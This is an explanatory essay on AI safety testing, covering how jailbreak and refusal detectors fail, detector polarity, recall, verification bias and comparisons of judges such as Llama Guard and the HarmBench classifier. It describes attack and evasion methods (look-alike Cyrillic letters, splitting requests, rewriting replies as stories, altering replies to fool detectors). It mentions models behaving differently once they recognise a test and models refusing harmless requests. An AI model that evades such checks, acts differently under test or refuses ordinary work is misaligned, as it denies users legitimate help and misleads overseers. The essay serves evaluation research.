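# What a safety test should conclude when its detector finds nothing

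## What it means for a safety test to find nothing

An AI safety test gives a model inputs and checks its outputs for signs of danger or safety. Developers run such tests before they release a model. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot a thousand harmful requests, such as requests for phishing emails, bomb-making steps or fake medical news. A second model checks each reply for harmful help and flags none, and the tester then has to write a verdict.

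A count of zero can't show whether the detector was working, because the tester would get the same result if a colleague had misconfigured it to return "no" every time. Most people would record the zero as a "pass", and they may well be right.

The second model here is a detector, meaning any rule, classifier or model that reads an output and reports whether a specified sign is present. Researchers also call it a judge, a scorer or an evaluator. If the detector runs and does not find its sign, the result is silence. A completed test that recorded no unsafe behaviour has a clean result. The test's default verdict is the conclusion it assigns to silence, whether someone thought about that conclusion or it came with the software.

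### Red-teaming, refusal tests and dangerous-capability tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments, describes a red team as a group of evaluators who look for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, and who can adapt their attacks to that system. Many of the attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety restrictions. People write some by hand and use programs to generate others in bulk.

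In a refusal test, the tester sends a fixed set of requests that the model should refuse and counts how often it does. Since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, testers often add harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers both kinds of request. In some refusal tests the detector looks for refusals, so finding none counts against the model.

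A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not it normally would, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding someone through making a pathogen. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, includes a small example based on hacking contests. The tester gives the model access to a sealed-off Linux machine that has a secret string, the "flag", somewhere on it. The detector checks only whether the flag appears in the model's submitted answer. If it doesn't, the model has failed the puzzle, which is somewhat reassuring to anyone worried about AI hackers.

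These tests cannot replace one another. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an attacker along a "misuse path", in which the model has hazardous knowledge, the attacker gets past its defences, and the model produces something the attacker can act on. The paper argues that a knowledge test alone overstates the danger, because a model can know something and still refuse to share it, while a refusal test alone understates it, because a model that nearly always refuses may still be very useful to an attacker on the few occasions when it complies. Harmfulness scores cover only the replies the model gave. So even taken at face value, the thousand clean replies are evidence about the chatbot's willingness to help, not about what it knows.

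### From input to verdict

Safety tests follow much the same steps whatever they look for, and someone makes a choice at each step. The first choice is which inputs to use. In garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, a "probe" sends prompts designed to make the model fail, and optional add-ons can paraphrase, translate or encode those prompts first. Even a thousand prompts cover only a small fraction of the ways people can phrase a harmful request.

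The model then produces its outputs under particular settings, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), a length limit, and a "temperature" that controls how random the wording is. Because of this randomness, the model can refuse a prompt one time and comply with the same prompt the next. According to garak's *FAQ*, the program collects several outputs for every prompt for this reason.

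Next, the detector checks each output. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the detectors used in red-teaming research into four kinds: lists of refusal phrases, trained classifiers, language models that follow a written judging prompt, and human annotators. Formally, all four do the same job, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes as a function J. J takes a reply and the prompt behind it, and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. A 0 means the detector found nothing. J has no third value for a reply that was blank, in Welsh, or too technical to judge.

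The tester also has to decide how to combine the zeros and ones. They can take many replies to each request and count the request as a success if any reply is harmful, or they can score a single reply. A request that draws a harmful reply with probability p on each independent try does so at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, a single try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, while a hundred tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. On the same model, a tester who scores one reply per request would therefore be much more likely to find nothing than one who scores a hundred.

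When a detector registers a hit, garak records the attempt as failing, and it defines the pass rate as 1 minus the attack success rate. An attempt with no hit therefore passes by default, and "100% passed" means only that the detectors flagged nothing. In the FAQ, the developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity, because the scores follow no common scale.

A measured harm rate depends on the whole testing chain. A tester can change the rate by changing the attack procedure or the scoring rule, even if the model stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that people still tend to write about the rate as though it were a property of the model.

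### The detector against the truth

Judging whether a detector is right requires a standard to compare it with. Chouldechova and colleagues use the term "oracle" for the standard the tester cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks the developer's policy. Testers seldom have expert rulings on a thousand replies, so they use a detector instead. A standard can also be precise but silly, as in the paper's example of a test that counts a reply as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus".

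Suppose the tester repeats the thousand requests on a weaker chatbot, and that 50 of the replies really are harmful. A decent but imperfect detector might sort them like this:

| | Reply really is harmful | Reply really is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 40 (hits, or true positives) | 19 (false alarms, or false positives) |
| Detector is silent | 10 (misses, or false negatives) | 931 (correct silences, or true negatives) |

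Recall is the share of harmful replies that the detector flags, which here is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags, which is 19 out of 950, or 2%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the test counts as producing unsafe behaviour. Here the test counts every flag, correct or not, so the rate is 59 out of 1,000, or 5.9%.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that the detector flags, here one in fifty. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 19 out of 59, or nearly a third. Harmless replies are so common here that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Precision, which garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* define as hits divided by all flags, is 68% here.

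The rates fit together in one formula, which Chouldechova and colleagues derive for the simple case of one reply per request and a detector whose error rates stay constant. If α is the true share of harmful replies, then on average

attack success rate = recall × α + false alarm rate × (1 − α).

With the numbers above, the reported rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.059. Misses lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it, so it can be close to the true rate just because the errors happen to offset each other.

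In the run with a thousand zeros, the top row of the table is empty, so the attack success rate is 0%. All thousand replies are in the bottom row, and the tester can't tell from the count how many are misses and how many are correct silences. The tester also can't calculate the detector's recall from this run. That requires running the detector on replies whose true labels people have already settled.

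If the detector flags 2% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe model should set off about twenty false alarms in a thousand replies. If the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or roughly two in a billion. A result with no flags therefore suggests that the detector is not behaving as it did when its false alarm rate was measured. The reason may be innocent, since a chatbot that returns the same stock refusal every time gives the detector little to flag by mistake, but the tester should still investigate.

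### Five explanations of a clean result

The thousand zeros could have come about in any of these ways:

1. The model is safe. It received requests that would have brought out the behaviour in an unsafe model, had every opportunity to comply, and did not.
2. The inputs never triggered the behaviour. The model would have helped if someone had asked in another language, or over twenty patient messages, or under cover of writing a novel. Giskard, which makes a scanning tool for AI agents, warns its own users that a scan that finds nothing only means that the generated scenarios did not break the agent.
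3. The model could not or did not show the behaviour. The requests were the right ones, but something about the test held the model back. Perhaps it lacked a tool that it would have in real use, or ran out of time, or recognised that it was in a test and behaved accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness.
4. The detector missed it. Harmful replies are sitting in the log and nobody has read them.
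5. The test broke. The model's server sent back error messages, or the detector crashed and the software filled the gap with a zero. One scorer in the Inspect tutorial marks a reply as incorrect if it finds no answer line there. That is sensible in the mathematics exam for which its authors wrote it. In a dangerous-capability test the same line of code would count a garbled reply as an inability, and so as reassurance.

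More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a tester can miss the best jailbreak and also use a poor detector. Each problem needs its own remedy, because reading a few dozen replies by hand would quickly expose a crashed server, and probably a very poor detector, but would not reveal an attack that nobody thought to try.

How much a result of zero shows depends on how well the tester can rule out the unwelcome explanations for it, and researchers differ in emphasis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists from 13 countries discussed at a meeting in May 2026, treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst that a model might do. It judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. For the thousand requests, that lower bound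 is zero, the same as before the test.

Kaur argues that a clean result still counts as evidence if an unsafe model would have been noticeably less likely to produce it, and so rejects the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. For a result to hold outside the test, Kaur requires enough trials to tell a signal from noise, inputs that resemble those the model will receive in use, and robustness beyond the particular prompts in the test.

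I don't think these two positions conflict as much as they seem to.

If a working test with a good detector finds nothing harmful in a thousand replies, the chatbot is very unlikely to comply with as many as one in twenty requests of the kind tested. The result is much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could get out of the chatbot in a month. A harmful reply is easier to interpret, because a single confirmed one shows that the model can produce it.

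### Pass, fail or inconclusive

The tester can choose between three verdicts. A pass means that the test gives good enough reason to believe the model lacks the behaviour it looks for. A fail means either that there is good enough reason to believe the model has the behaviour or, under a rule that requires the developer to prove safety, that the developer has not done so. An inconclusive verdict means that the result does not favour either answer strongly enough to act on.

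Developers do sometimes call a result inconclusive. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. That test had found something, but doubts about what a test measures apply equally when it finds nothing, and a developer then has much less reason to raise them.

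Testers can also use "inconclusive" to avoid ever deciding. No finite set of prompts covers every possible jailbreak, so a strict enough tester could call every test that finds nothing inconclusive, and somebody would still have to decide whether to release the model.

If the tester knew which explanation was true, some verdicts would be obvious. A safe model should pass, and a run of server errors cannot support a pass. The right verdict is less clear for a chatbot that would have complied in Welsh, or one that held back because it recognised the test. But the tester usually knows only that the count is zero. Which verdict does each of the five explanations justify, and how much must a tester do to rule out the other four before writing "pass"?

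## Detectors that look for refusals and detectors that look for harm

Suppose the tester who got a thousand zeros had instead used a detector that searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts the attack as successful when it finds none. The attack success rate would still be 0%, but it would now mean that the detector had found a refusal in all thousand replies. If a colleague had misconfigured this detector so that it never found anything, the tester would have known within minutes, because the software would have reported an attack success rate of 100%.

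Some detectors look for a sign of danger, such as instructions for making a bomb, while others look for a sign of safety, such as a refusal. This difference is called polarity. When the detector finds nothing, the test records a pass if it was looking for danger and a fail if it was looking for safety. Both kinds of test report their results as an attack success rate, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell which kind produced it.

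### One refusal, two verdicts

garak has detectors with opposite rules in a single module of its code. MitigationBypass searches a reply for refusals and warnings from a fixed list, ignoring capital letters, and scores a hit if it finds none. The developers took the phrases from ChatGPT's replies in ShareGPT, a collection of chat logs. Prefixes scores a hit when a reply starts with a common refusal phrase. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" would normally pass MitigationBypass and fail Prefixes.

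Both rules are reasonable, because the meaning of a refusal depends on what the tester asked. A model should refuse a request for nerve gas but not one for a cake recipe.

Researchers call the rule in MitigationBypass string matching. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) credits the version it tested to Andy Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 published a method for generating jailbreaks automatically. The rule appeals to researchers who try thousands of attacks, because they need a verdict on each and searching for "I'm sorry" takes very little computation. But it counts a reply as dangerous whenever the reply lacks a familiar refusal phrase, and never checks for harm.

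garak lists MitigationBypass as a detector for English, so a polite refusal in Welsh would probably count as a successful attack. A harm detector that worked only in English would probably stay silent on a bomb recipe in Welsh, and the recipe would pass. garak's newer ModernBERTRefusal, a classifier with about 19,900 synthetic training examples, should recognise many refusals that aren't on any list. Its polarity is the same, though: if it finds no refusal, it scores a hit.

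When a request is harmless, a refusal counts against the model. Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of test prompts, to measure exaggerated safety. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes exaggerated safety as refusing clearly safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be one such prompt. If a refusal detector finds nothing in the answer, the model passes.

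Chao and colleagues ran a similar check on two older models, Vicuna and Llama-2, with 100 harmless requests. Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama-2 more than 60%. In the same paper, two of the four jailbreak methods never succeeded against Llama-2. Their 0% success rate is less impressive because Llama-2 also refused most of the harmless requests.

A detector can look for signs of safety other than refusals. In garak's "Misleading" category, the tester puts false claims to a model, and three detectors check whether the reply refutes or contradicts the claim. They score a hit if they find neither. Other detectors look for harm directly. For example, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labels conversations safe or unsafe. Chao and colleagues instructed it to accept replies that open with "Sure" and repeat the request but contain nothing harmful, a distinction that a list of refusal phrases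 can't make.

| Detector or test | What the detector looks for | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| MitigationBypass (garak) | A refusal or warning phrase | Fail |
| ModernBERTRefusal (garak) | A refusal in any wording | Fail |
| Prefixes (garak) | A refusal phrase at the start of the reply | Pass |
| XSTest's harmless requests | A refusal | Pass |
| "Misleading" detectors (garak) | A refutation or contradiction of a false claim | Fail |
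| Llama Guard | Unsafe content | Pass |

### What low recall does to the reported rate

The weaker chatbot from the earlier example gave 50 harmful replies to a thousand harmful requests, so its true rate of harmful replies is 5%. Suppose 800 of its other replies are refusals. The remaining 150 are harmless but not refusals, because the chatbot misunderstood the request, went off topic, or wrote a phishing email too vague to fool anyone.

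A refusal detector with 90% recall and no false alarms finds 720 of the 800 refusals. It finds nothing in the other 280 replies, and the test counts these as successful attacks, so the reported rate is 28%. A harm detector with 40% recall and no false alarms finds 20 of the 50 harmful replies, so the reported rate is 2%.

If each detector's recall is halved, the refusal detector finds only 360 refusals and its reported rate rises to 64%. The harm detector finds only 10 harmful replies and its reported rate falls to 1%.

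| True rate: 5% | Original recall | Half that recall | No recall at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal detector reports | 28% | 64% | 100% |
| Harm detector reports | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Low recall therefore exaggerates danger when the detector looks for refusals, and hides danger when it looks for harm. Without false alarms, the earlier formula for the harm detector shrinks to recall × α, where α is the true share of harmful replies. If ρ is the share of replies that are refusals, then

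refusal detector's reported rate = 1 − recall × ρ.

This formula doesn't contain α. Even with perfect recall, the refusal detector would report 20%, four times the true rate, because it would still count the 150 vague and off-topic replies. A better phrase list could remove at most 80 of the detector's 230 errors in the first run.

False alarms have the opposite effects. AVISE, another tool for testing language models, has "I cannot" among its refusal patterns. Those words also occur in "I cannot stress enough how important it is to keep the mixture cold". If a refusal detector mistakes a harmful reply like that for a refusal, the test passes the reply and misses the danger.

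The word "recall" can mislead a tester because garak defines it as the share of real failures that a detector scores as hits, whatever the detector searches for. If harmful replies are the failures, the refusal detector in the example has 100% recall both before and after the halving, since it scores all 50 harmful replies as hits each time. But its precision falls from 50 in 280 (18%) to 50 in 640 (8%). A tester who reads "100% recall" in a table needs to know whether it refers to refusals or to failures.

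### Six detectors on the same 300 replies

Real detectors make both kinds of error. In 2024 Chao and colleagues measured these errors in six detectors, using the same 300 prompts and replies for each. Of these, 200 came from jailbreak attempts and 100 were harmless examples from XSTest. Three experts labelled the jailbreak replies, agreeing with one another about 95% of the time, and their majority vote was used as the correct label.

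The published error rates imply that 110 of the 300 replies (37%) were harmful. This count makes it possible to calculate the attack success rate each detector would have reported.

| Detector | Harmless replies counted as successful attacks | Harmful replies missed | Attack success rate it would report (truth: 37%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
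| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |

String matching would have reported twice the true rate, and the first Llama Guard little more than half of it. A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far a tester can trust it when it finds nothing. Llama Guard agreed with the experts more often than string matching did, 72% of the time against 56%, but it would have missed 67 of the 110 harmful replies, while string matching would have missed only 10.

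The XSTest examples make string matching look worse than it would in an ordinary jailbreak test. A helpful answer to a harmless question usually contains no refusal phrase, so string matching counts it as a successful attack. But the XSTest examples can account for at most 100 of the 122 harmless replies that string matching got wrong. At least 22 of the errors were among the 90 harmless replies to jailbreak attempts, so string matching did badly there too.

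These figures are out of date, because testers now have far stronger models to use as detectors. Even within this comparison, the share of harmful replies missed fell from 60.9% with the first Llama Guard to 10.9% with the second.

Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as their standard detector, partly because anyone can download it and partly because it raised relatively few false alarms. They call this preference conservative and acknowledge that it may lower the success rates they report. In a benchmark that ranks attacks, a conservative detector avoids counting failed attacks as successes. Someone deciding whether to release a model may prefer to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer successful attacks.

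### What changes when only the detector changes

A tester can measure how much a result depends on the detector by scoring the same replies with two different detectors. Erez, Hofman and colleagues did this with garak in *When Scanners Lie* (2026). They scanned three models three times each, using up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories, and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored every reply with garak's default detectors, most of which follow fixed rules, and again with the language model Grok-4.1, which followed a general judging prompt.

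In 22 of the 25 categories, the two verdicts on the same replies to the same attacks differed more than 5% of the time, which is the paper's threshold for calling a category unstable. In six categories, they differed more than half the time.

Disagreement between detectors doesn't show which one is wrong, so the researchers used GPT-5.2 as a referee. Across the 22 unstable categories, the default detectors agreed with the referee 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time, though the default detectors did better in four of those categories. GPT-5.2 matched a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200 replies, which gives some support for using it as a referee, but the annotator was the paper's first author.

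The most extreme category was "Misleading", where the two verdicts differed on 97% of replies and the default detector was right only 2% of the time. Random guessing would have been far more accurate, so ordinary noise doesn't explain the result. Either something had reversed the verdicts, or the detector was giving the same wrong verdict almost every time.

Erez and colleagues don't explain the figure, but it is probably high because MitigationBypass checks for refusals, while this probe calls for corrections. garak lists MitigationBypass for the probe alongside the three detectors that look for a refutation or contradiction. When a tester puts a false claim to a model, the model has no reason to refuse, and a good reply corrects the claim. A reply such as "In fact, the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon" contains no refusal phrase, so MitigationBypass would score it as a successful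 attack.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has a record in which all four detectors scored the same 150 replies from the model Mistral-Small-24B. MitigationBypass passed none of them. A refutation classifier passed 123, a keyword search for refutations passed 122, and a contradiction classifier passed 55. If most replies in the scanner study were also refutations, a detector that failed nearly all of them would have an accuracy close to zero.

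This explanation holds only if the scan's verdicts came from MitigationBypass. garak's current documentation lists the refutation classifier as the probe's main detector and MitigationBypass as an additional one. The AVID record doesn't include the version of garak that produced it.

The refutation classifier is unlikely to be the source of verdicts that were wrong 98% of the time, because it passed 123 of Mistral's 150 replies. It may still have weaknesses. According to Hugging Face's *refutation detector distilbert*, the description page for a classifier of the same name, its data consist of the first sentences of replies that GPT-3.5 gave in June 2023. It might therefore do badly on a newer model that opens with a pleasantry and corrects the claim three sentences later.

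If MitigationBypass caused the low accuracy, reversing its verdicts would raise accuracy to about 98% but would not make the detector useful. If a detector fails every reply, reversing it makes it pass every reply, including those in which the model went along with the false claim.

Even detectors of the right polarity can give different results. In AVID's record for another model, Kimi K2, the refutation classifier passed 113 of 150 replies, the contradiction classifier 69 and the keyword search 67. All three look for much the same sign, but a tester could report a failure rate of 25% or 55% depending on which one they used.

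### A jailbreak detector that found only non-refusals

A detector may not detect what its name suggests. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues studied attacks that disguise a request, for instance by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. They sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, each in plain text and in disguise. One of their detectors was a jailbreak judge, a language model meant to flag successful attacks.

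The researchers checked the judge on replies to the harmless requests in plain text. None of these requests was an attack, so every flag was an error. The judge flagged between 61% and 70% of the replies, depending on the model. On the harmful requests, the attack success rate it reported was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate. The judge was flagging replies in which the model hadn't refused, and the researchers had been treating those flags as evidence of harm. They discarded every attack success rate they had measured with it.

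This fault would have been hard to notice with harmful requests alone. A model that answers a harmful request without refusing has often written something harmful, so a non-refusal detector and a harm detector give similar results. On harmless requests their results differ, because a helpful answer is neither a refusal nor harmful.

The researchers based their results on a separate refusal judge, which also had a weakness. Models sometimes just repeat disguised text back, and the judge was instructed to count such an echo as a refusal. In a control test, it classified all 1,500 items consisting only of disguised text as refusals. The researchers therefore recalculated their results without the echoes and kept only those that changed little. The results for the look-alike letters passed this check on all four models.

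All four models refused between 91% and 99% of the disguised harmful requests, but they also refused between 30% and 99% of the disguised harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both. In plain text, it had refused 92% of the harmful requests and only 10% of the harmless ones, so it could distinguish them when they weren't disguised.

Much of the change in Llama-3.1-8B came from the wording around the request rather than the strange letters. The attack includes a sentence saying that the request is encoded. When the researchers put that sentence before harmless plain-text requests, the model refused 83% of them.

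Zhang and colleagues object to testing disguised text with only harmful requests, because a model that recognises harm and a model that refuses anything odd then get the same score. Even a perfect refusal detector couldn't tell these models apart, since it can only show that a model refused, not why. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse disguised text in general. A blanket refusal might be sensible, since few legitimate users write in a mixture of alphabets.

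The paper lists twelve faults that its authors found in their own methods. Six of them made models look safer than they were, while the jailbreak judge made attacks look more successful than they were. The authors argue that a broken safety test reports by default that no attack succeeded, which gives nobody a reason to look for the fault. This describes tests that look for harm well, but a broken list of refusal phrases reports that every attack succeeded, and somebody will probably investigate that.

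### Checking for refusal and then for content

One remedy is to check for refusal and harm in turn. StrongREJECT, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, uses what Zhang and colleagues describe as a graded rubric "gated on refusal". A reply that the detector classifies as a refusal gets no credit as an attack, and any other reply gets a rating for its content. In general form, a scoring rule of this kind is

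score = (1 − refused) × content rating,

where "refused" is 1 or 0 and the rating is higher for more usable harmful content. Souly and colleagues had found that detectors with only a yes-or-no verdict gave attackers credit for replies containing nothing usable.

In the example with 1,000 replies, this design removes most of the exaggeration. The 150 vague or off-topic replies and the 80 missed refusals get past the refusal check, but both groups should receive a content rating near zero.

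Like a harm detector, the combined test still passes a reply when the content rating finds nothing. It can also miss a harmful reply at either of two steps. Suppose the refusal check misclassifies 10% of harmful replies as refusals, perhaps because they begin "I can't recommend this, but here is how people do it", and the content rating recognises 40% of the rest. Of the 50 harmful replies, the refusal check sends 45 to the content rating, which catches 18. The combined test therefore reports a harm rate of 1.8%, compared with 2% for the harm detector alone.

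The content rating is also limited by the rater's knowledge. A rater who can't tell a working chemical synthesis from confident nonsense may score either one too high or too low. If the test scores each reply separately, an attacker who splits a project into twenty innocent-looking questions may get complete instructions while every reply scores low.

A model that refuses everything still gets a perfect result. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to both StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, arguing that they improve the scoring of replies to harmful requests but that better scoring can't show how a model responds to harmless ones. A tester can fix this with little extra work by sending matched harmless requests through the same attack and reporting both refusal rates.

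A tester can also run a refusal detector and a harm detector on every reply and keep their verdicts separate. If neither raises false alarms, everything the harm detector flags is harmful and nothing the refusal detector flags is. The true rate of harmful replies must then lie between the share the harm detector flags and the share the refusal detector leaves unflagged, which in the example are 2% and 28%. If both detectors had half the recall, the range would widen to between 1% and 64%, so worse detectors give a visibly less precise answer.

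Keeping the verdicts separate also shows the tester which replies to read. In the original example, 260 replies set off neither detector: 80 refusals, 150 harmless non-refusals, and all 30 harmful replies that the harm detector missed. Output that a safety filter has cut off may also set off neither detector. Someone could read 260 short replies in a day or two, and would find more harmful ones than the harm detector found in the whole set.

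If the refusal detector mistakes some harmful replies for refusals, the count of non-refusals will omit them, and the true rate of harmful replies may exceed the supposed upper limit.

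## Measuring how much a detector misses

In the examples so far, each detector's recall was given. In practice, a tester has to measure it, and recall is harder to measure than precision, the share of flags that are correct.

People often check only the replies that a detector flags, which is enough to calculate its precision but not its recall. With the weaker chatbot from the earlier example, they could calculate precision by reading the 59 flagged replies. To calculate recall, they would also need to know about the 10 harmful replies that the detector missed, which are among the 941 unflagged ones. If they read 59 of the unflagged replies at random, they would have a roughly even chance of finding none of those 10.

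Many papers report a false negative rate, which should mean the share of harmful replies that the detector missed, or 1 minus recall. The denominator is worth checking. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of temporal and linguistic weaknesses in language models, reports a rate of 9.6% and interprets it as one violation missed in every ten. But the 26 misses are 9.6% of all 270 expert-labelled replies, including the harmless ones. The study's other figures imply that about 195 replies were harmful, so the detector missed about 13% of them.

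### Labels for flagged outputs only

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels to test how far researchers can trust the detectors that score jailbreak attacks. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A first detector, a scoring model from the StrongREJECT project, rated the harmfulness of each output from 0 to 1. People then labelled only outputs rated above 0.5.

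The researchers did this to save money. One of the attacks makes as many as 10,000 attempts per request, and most attempts fail. Labelling the outputs the detector didn't flag would have spent the budget on refusals and irrelevant text that almost anyone would call safe.

The labellers rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of these flags were right and 78% were false alarms. (The paper prints these two percentages the wrong way round.) False alarms on this scale distort published results. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate ranked last after the researchers multiplied each rate by the detector's precision.

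The labels can't show how much harm the first detector missed. It had caught all 1,437 harmful outputs that people labelled, so recall calculated from these labels would be 100% even if the unread outputs included another ten thousand harmful ones.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Suppose a hospital screens people for cancer and performs a biopsy only on those with a positive result. Nobody discovers the tumours that the screening missed, so the screening seems to catch every tumour. It also seems to flag a larger share of healthy people than it does, because the biopsy records leave out the healthy people it cleared.

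Schwinn and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors make attacks look more successful than they are, and labelling the flagged outputs is a sensible way to find out. The same method can't help a tester whose detector flags nothing, because there are no flagged outputs to label.

The researchers also ran four other detectors on the labelled outputs, and the labels can show which harmful outputs these four missed. Half the sample was harmful, and on average the four did little better than chance. The sample was unusually difficult because the first detector had already filtered out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, along with any harm it tends to overlook. The four would probably be more accurate on an ordinary mix of replies.

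For several kinds of request, the four detectors agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. So when one detector finds nothing, a tester can't safely rely on a second to check that result.

### Recall on fully labelled sets

Researchers can avoid verification bias by labelling every output in a set, whether or not a detector flagged it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) tested four detectors on 596 replies that three people had each labelled. One was HarmBench's own classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful replies. The other three were small general-purpose language models given a short judging prompt.

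| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% |

A tester who checked only the flagged replies would have chosen Qwen2.5-7B. It flagged about 50 replies, 47 of them correctly, but it missed most of the roughly 270 replies that people had labelled harmful.

Gao and Schwinn and colleagues both recommend multiplying the attack success rate by precision, which removes the false alarms. For Qwen2.5-7B this lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, when the true figure is 45%. As Gao points out, it does nothing about misses. A full correction also divides by recall:

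true rate = attack success rate × precision ÷ recall.

The three general-purpose models are small and Gao did not tune the prompt, so their recall is weak evidence of what a strong current model could do.

The HarmBench classifier's 97% comes from replies its developers collected to validate it, and the classifier has done worse elsewhere. In a study by Wan and colleagues, the first author labelled all 1,040 replies that one attack drew from two older models, including those the classifier had not flagged. The classifier had missed 21 of the 48 harmful replies. It missed 5 of the 22 from Llama-2 and 16 of the 26 from Llama-3.

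Fourteen of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. People can reasonably disagree about when a made-up news story becomes harmful, so some of these "misses" may reflect a different standard of harm. But a tester who shared the annotator's standard would still have missed most of the harmful Llama-3 replies.

A detector's recall can also change with the style of a reply, even when the content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) took 100 replies, half of them harmful, from those that Chao and colleagues had used to compare six detectors. It had a language model rewrite each reply in three styles: a list of bullet points, a news report and a story. Human annotators labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The table gives the share of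 harmful replies that each of four detectors missed.

| Detector | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The sample had only 50 harmful replies, so the rise in WildGuard's miss rate from 2% to 12% represents five more misses. The HarmBench classifier's rise is harder to dismiss, because it missed three times as many story versions as originals. A model that tends to answer in narrative form could appear safer in a test that uses this classifier than a model that gives the same dangerous content in a list.

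None of these rewrites was meant to deceive anyone. When Eiras and colleagues altered replies specifically to mislead the detectors, WildGuard missed every harmful reply, although it had been the most accurate of the four on the originals.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six detectors on two sets of human-labelled replies. Five of the six need a general language model as a judge, and Mu gave all five the same one so that differences between them would come from their methods. JADES did best on both sets. It breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each.

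One set, JailMeter-Eva, contains no refusals, and 73 of its 330 replies are harmful. Mu's accuracy and F1 figures imply that JADES caught 67 of the 73 (92%), StrongREJECT 65 (89%) and JailbreakBench's detector 55 (75%). JailbreakBench's detector was still 85.5% accurate. On this set, a detector that never flagged anything would be 78% accurate, because most replies are harmless.

The JADES team also built the other set, JailbreakQR, and its labels may reflect the team's own idea of a successful jailbreak. A different team built JailMeter-Eva to go with a rival detector, so JADES's lead on that set is more convincing.

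Together these studies give six recall figures for the HarmBench classifier:

| Replies | Share of harmful replies caught |
|---|---|
| HarmBench's validation set (Gao) | 97% |
| JailbreakBench sample, original wording (Eiras and colleagues) | 88% |
| JailbreakQR (Mu) | about 86% |
| Llama-2 under one attack (Wan and colleagues) | 77% |
| JailbreakBench sample, rewritten as stories (Eiras and colleagues) | 64% |
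| Llama-3 under the same attack (Wan and colleagues) | 38% |

Some of the spread comes from small samples and annotators' different standards. Even so, a tester who quotes the 97% for a new model assumes that the model's replies resemble those in the validation set.

### F1 scores in garak and PyRIT

The developers of garak now score many of its detectors on labelled replies. They rank the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

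F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A detector with an F1 above 0.8 goes into the top tier, "Excellent". A detector with 100% precision and 68% recall has an F1 of 0.81, and so does one with 68% precision and 100% recall. Given 100 harmful replies, the first misses 32 and the second misses none. A tester who wants to know what it means when a detector finds nothing should prefer the second, but both are rated "Excellent".

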